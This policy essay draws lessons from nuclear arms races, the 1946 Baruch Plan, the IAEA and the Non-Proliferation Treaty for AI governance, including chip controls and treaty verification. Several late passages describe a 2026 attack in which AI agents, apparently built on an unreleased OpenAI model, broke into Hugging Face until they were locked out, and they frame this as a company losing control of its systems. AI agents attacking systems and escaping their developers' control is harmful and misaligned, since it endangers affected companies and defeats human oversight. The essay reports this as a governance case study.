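A simple example shows the value of finding out whether a rival is racing. Suppose that a rival's victory would do 100 units of harm, and that a crash programme would prevent it but add 10 units of harm through added danger. If there is a 20 per cent chance that the rival is racing, holding back does 20 units of harm on average, so it makes sense to start the programme. A government that could find out for certain would need the programme only one time in five, which would reduce the average harm from 10 to 2. If the chance is already 90 per cent, finding out reduces the average harm only from 10 to 9. Belfield's advice therefore matters most to people who are unsure what a rival is doing, and there is more reason to be unsure about China's aims than about its factories.

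The National Institute for Public Policy, a Washington think tank, describes the United States as publicly committed to winning an AI race. In February 2025 Vice President J.D. Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. Such a public commitment can create a race even if China was not already racing, because Chinese leaders have to plan for what American officials say they will do.

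Finding out is also harder than it was in 1961, when a satellite could photograph a missile site. Even physical evidence did not always convince people. In an essay for the Federation of American Scientists, Panda writes that American aircraft picked up radioactive debris from the first Soviet bomb in 1949. Analysts disagreed about whether the debris came from a weapon, and Truman seems to have doubted for years that the Soviet Union had the bomb.

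One reader of Belfield's essay fairly objected that racing against Hitler or Khrushchev looks foolish only in hindsight, given the harm the opposite mistake might have done. Another pointed out that both of the essay's main cases support its warning. Belfield mentions cases on the other side only briefly. For example, American officials expected the Soviet Union to need about ten years to build an atomic bomb, and it needed four. But other examples also support the warning. In the mid-1950s the United States built more than 2,500 bombers, partly in response to a Soviet fleet that turned out to have about 30 of its new long-range type. In the 1970s the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret biological weapons programme, partly because it wrongly assumed that the United States was doing the same.

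Belfield accepted that the early decisions were defensible given the evidence at the time, but replied that strikingly little changed when better evidence arrived. This version of the lesson survives the hindsight objection. It also applies to AI, where companies have already committed money to new data centres and would find it painful to learn that they need not hurry.

### Secrecy and the power of experts

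Secrecy helped the mistaken belief in a missile gap survive. Few people could see the estimates, and the Army and Navy's doubts carried little weight. The officials who corrected it classified the correction above top secret. Ellsberg came to think that his security clearances had misled him, because secret knowledge is flattering and the people who share it tend to trust one another.

Publishing the truth had its own risks. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, announced in a speech that the United States was far ahead of the Soviet Union. The speech may have made Khrushchev readier to gamble on putting missiles in Cuba the next year. Belfield suggests that it humiliated Khrushchev and led to the test of the Tsar Bomba, the largest bomb ever exploded, nine days later, but Khrushchev had announced that test four days before Gilpatric spoke.

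AI developers have good reasons to keep some things secret, such as a model's weights. The case for secrecy is weaker for estimates of how far ahead a rival is, because outsiders can correct those estimates only if they can see them. The public can learn far more about Chinese AI than Ellsberg's neighbours could about Soviet missiles, since many Chinese companies release their models. The public knows much less about the strongest systems inside American companies, and OpenAI limited even the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

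Belfield's third lesson is about people who can refuse to take part. Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project after learning that Germany had no bomb to deter, and officials threatened to deport him if he told his colleagues why. In 1949 Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and other leading physicists advised against building the hydrogen bomb. The government overruled them, and several then helped to build it. One of Belfield's readers objected that the scientists had used their power very effectively, but to further a mistake. This lesson is therefore of little use without the first, because experts who are wrong about the race will use their influence to speed it up.

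AI researchers have more bargaining power in one respect, since they can move to a competitor. That option also weakens their threat to leave, because the competitor may be building the same thing.

### The failed plan of 1946

The United States proposed giving up its atomic bombs while it was still the only country that had them. In early 1946 a State Department committee asked a group of consultants, including Oppenheimer, how the world could control atomic energy. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes the resulting Acheson-Lilienthal Report as the most detailed American plan of the period.

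The consultants did not think inspections would be enough. They wanted an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations to own every uranium mine and refinery and every plant that could help make a bomb. It would spread these plants among many countries so that none would have a great advantage if the arrangement collapsed. Countries could still run power stations on "denatured" fuel that was supposed to be useless for weapons. The consultants were mistaken, because it is not technically possible to denature fuel in this way.

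Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan, and Baruch made it harsher. He wanted violators punished swiftly, possibly by atomic attack, with no member of the Security Council able to veto the punishment. He also wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet uranium, before the United States gave up anything important. Andrei Gromyko answered for the Soviet Union with a plan to destroy all atomic bombs within three months, at a time when only the United States had any.

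Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, objected that Baruch was asking the Soviet Union to give up its only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, before the United States decided whether to go ahead. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that rivals will not see terms as fair if those terms lock in one country's lead.

An AI treaty could easily have the same fault. Suppose one country has 10 million advanced chips and another has 2 million. A freeze would preserve the five-to-one ratio, so the second country would probably refuse. A common ceiling of 10 million would let the second country catch up, so the first would have little reason to sign. To get both to agree, negotiators would need to offer something else, such as access to the first country's models.

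Either side can be suspicious of the other's proposals. In July 2025 the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, presented a plan for global AI governance and proposed a new world body for AI, the National Institute for Public Policy reports. American officials trying to stay ahead may distrust that offer as Stalin distrusted Baruch's.

Fairer terms would probably not have saved the 1946 plan. Zaidi and Dafoe think it would have failed even without some of the obstacles it faced. Stalin had already committed to building a bomb. Many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years, partly because General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart. By mid-1946, both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda.

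Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them where to aim in a war, and no treaty wording could have prevented this. AI inspections would create a similar problem, since anyone who could confirm that a laboratory was not automating its research would probably learn how its best methods worked.

### What inspectors and treaties controlled

Later international agreements imposed weaker controls than the Baruch Plan proposed. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, owns no mines and cannot forbid a country to build a reactor. It keeps accounts of nuclear material and sends inspectors to check them. The Nonproliferation Treaty of 1968 made these inspections compulsory for every member without nuclear weapons.

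| Plan or institution | What it controlled or would have controlled | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Acheson-Lilienthal Report, March 1946 | Ownership of all uranium mining, refining and dangerous plants | Became the basis of the Baruch Plan |
| Baruch Plan, June 1946 | Ownership of the most dangerous plants and inspection of the rest, with punishment that nobody could veto | Ten countries voted for it; the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which killed it |
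| Gromyko Plan, June 1946 | Possession of atomic bombs, with penalties left to each country's own law | Unacceptable to the United States |
| IAEA, 1957 | Use of nuclear material, through accounts and inspections | Still operating |
| Nonproliferation Treaty, 1968 | Which countries may have nuclear weapons | In force since 1970; nine countries now have the weapons |

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a bargain in which countries without the bomb promise not to get one and receive help with peaceful nuclear technology, and the five that had tested one before 1967 promise to work towards disarmament. Law and Ho point out that the IAEA likewise both promotes nuclear technology and controls it. Poorer countries have a reason to let the agency's inspectors in because it also helps them use the technology.

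According to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, the two superpowers cooperated because neither wanted more countries to have nuclear weapons. McNamara had expected that eight more might have them by 1973. Of those eight, China, India and Israel have them today. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them, while Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany never built any. The Non-Proliferation Treaty deserves only part of the credit, because American promises of protection also mattered to several of these countries. The treaty also failed to stop Iraq from hiding a weapons programme from inspectors until its defeat in 1991, or North Korea from leaving the treaty in 2003 and testing a bomb three years later.

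Washington and Moscow could agree on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty while they were enemies because it left both their arsenals alone. A similar agreement on AI might keep the most dangerous models away from terrorists and smaller states without asking the United States or China to slow down. It would not reduce the danger that either country loses control of its own system. Boudreaux and colleagues doubt that even a limited agreement is likely until the major powers share some idea of what a stable balance in AI would look like.

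### Can chips stand in for uranium?

All these arrangements relied on the fact that a bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are rare and very hard to make. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a weapon and uses that figure to decide how closely to inspect.

People who want to control AI in a similar way usually propose counting chips. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn reject the comparison in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). They accept that chip production is concentrated. Nvidia dominates the design of advanced chips, Taiwan's TSMC makes most of them, and TSMC depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. But they expect Chinese companies to catch up eventually, and they point to large-scale smuggling of Nvidia's chips into China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate on 3 December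 2026 that he now believes such smuggling is happening, according to PBS News.

The bigger difficulty, which Panda also raises, is that computing power has no clear equivalent of those 8 kilograms. Any limit would also have to keep falling as training methods improve, whereas physics restricts how far bomb-makers can reduce the material they need. Suppose that training a certain dangerous model takes 10,000 chips today, and that better methods cut that number by two-thirds every year. After four years about 120 chips would be enough, and inspectors would have to find equipment that fits in a cupboard instead of a warehouse.

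Stealing a model's weights also differs from stealing plutonium, which leaves the owner with less and gives the thief enough for a bomb or two. A thief can copy weights without limit and needs far fewer chips to run the model than its developer used to train it. Generous, Cook and Pruet of Los Alamos write in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (2025) that preventing access to what AI knows "seems impossible at the moment", partly because freely available models are not far behind the best commercial ones.

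Chip controls can still delay frontier AI, because training it takes enormous numbers of chips in a few large buildings. Mauricio Baker, whose study of arms control Hatz reviews, thinks verification could become no harder than problems nuclear inspectors have already handled, if governments prepare the methods early and concentrate on hardware. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) argues that nuclear-style control may suit AI that is very dangerous, expensive to acquire, and dependent on physical assets that somebody can monitor. For AI that is dangerous but easy to get, Vermeer suggests looking at genetic engineering instead. A model may move from the first category to the second within a few years, so a chip treaty would protect people only briefly unless its limits kept changing.

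### A general-purpose technology

Horowitz and Kahn's wider objection is that AI is a technology useful in almost every kind of work, not a weapon. Nuclear power, by contrast, provides less than a tenth of the world's energy. A treaty that kept AI from spreading would therefore require its members to give up far more than the Nonproliferation Treaty does. They would rather strengthen bodies that already set standards for particular uses, and offer the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization as models. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) similarly argued that AI development involves too many firms and countries to control tightly, so governments should work on norms of responsible behaviour.

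This argument is convincing for most AI, since software that reads X-rays or drafts letters doesn't need a nuclear-style inspectorate. It is less convincing for the risk of losing control of AI, because product standards apply mainly when somebody sells or uses a product, and the model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face was still unreleased.

Horowitz and Kahn also say that the value of nuclear weapons depends on whether a country has them, while the value of AI rises gradually with its quality. Wohlstetter would have disagreed about the bomb, because he spent years arguing that a few vulnerable weapons might deter nobody. Zaidi and Dafoe describe the difference better when they say that the value of nuclear weapons levels off once a country can be sure of retaliating. They see no such plateau for AI. Superpowers with thousands of warheads could accept limits because another thousand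 would have gained them little. A country that expects each improvement in AI to bring a further advantage gives up more by agreeing to stop.

People can learn from a failed nuclear plan even if they would never copy it. In 1972 the US Congress published the House Foreign Affairs Committee's study *The Baruch Plan* because the committee thought the reasons for the plan's failure would help American negotiators in the next round of missile talks with Moscow. Zaidi and Dafoe caution that the failure is a single case that might have turned out differently by chance. They recommend studying the decisions along the way rather than the result.

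Some of those decisions could easily recur. Baruch spent months fighting over the veto, although it hardly mattered. Any country that broke the treaty would have faced the threat of war with or without a veto. But he had told the public that the point was vital and could not then back down. American scientists put more effort into the domestic law on atomic energy than into the international plan, and the two debates became entangled in party politics. Congress is now considering AI bills while the White House talks of a race with China, so campaigners for AI safety may have to divide their efforts in the same way.

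### Restraint without a Hiroshima

The atomic bombings of 1945 showed governments that the weapons worked. Zaidi and Dafoe count this "visceral example" of danger among the main differences between nuclear weapons and AI, whose risks can sound theoretical or fantastic. Panda thinks AI may never have such a moment because it may spread gradually, as electricity did.

A public disaster can convince two rival governments at once that a technology is too dangerous to rush, whereas private warnings may convince only one. Suppose each government has a 40 per cent chance of being convinced. If they judge independently, from secret evidence, the chance that both are convinced is 16 per cent. If one public event convinces either both or neither, the chance is 40 per cent. Each government would also know that the other had seen the same evidence, which makes it easier to trust the other's reasons for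 wanting an agreement.

Hiroshima did not produce restraint. It helped the Acheson-Lilienthal Report's proposal for international control gain consideration, but it also demonstrated the bomb's power, which led Stalin to speed up his bomb project and Britain to restart its own. The Cuban Missile Crisis did more for arms control. It killed very few people, but it frightened both leaders at once, and within a year their governments had set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow and signed a treaty banning all but underground nuclear tests.

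The AI incidents of 2026 were public, but nobody could understand them at a glance. The attack on Hugging Face did not kill anyone, and investigators needed days with the records to work out what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot". On 28 July, about two weeks after Hugging Face locked the agents out, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

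The letter is the clearest case so far of AI experts using the power that Belfield told them to keep. In July 1945 Leo Szilard, who had first thought of the nuclear chain reaction, collected 70 signatures on a petition to limit the use of the bomb, but the secretary of state kept it from reaching Truman. The AI employees' letter was public, so nobody could intercept it. They also asked for the means to slow down rather than an immediate halt, which made it easier for people who disagreed about the danger to sign.

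Their employers moved in the same direction. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported the call. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed giving the government power to block risky training and having companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next. Amodei still opposes a general pause. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that an industry shapes for its own benefit.

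It is hard to say how much of this the incidents caused, because many of the people involved had worried about AI for years. They have made slowing down a respectable subject in American politics, but Congress has passed none of the federal bills, and no agreement with China has followed. The signatories already knew the technology firsthand, whereas Hiroshima convinced people who had never heard of fission.

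Chinese leaders may also have drawn a different lesson from the same events. An attack by American AI agents on an American company shows that the company lost control of them, but it also shows how well they can break into computers. China's state security minister already considers American AI a threat to the country's infrastructure, so the attack gives the government a reason to build similar agents, much as Hiroshima gave Stalin a reason to build an atomic bomb.
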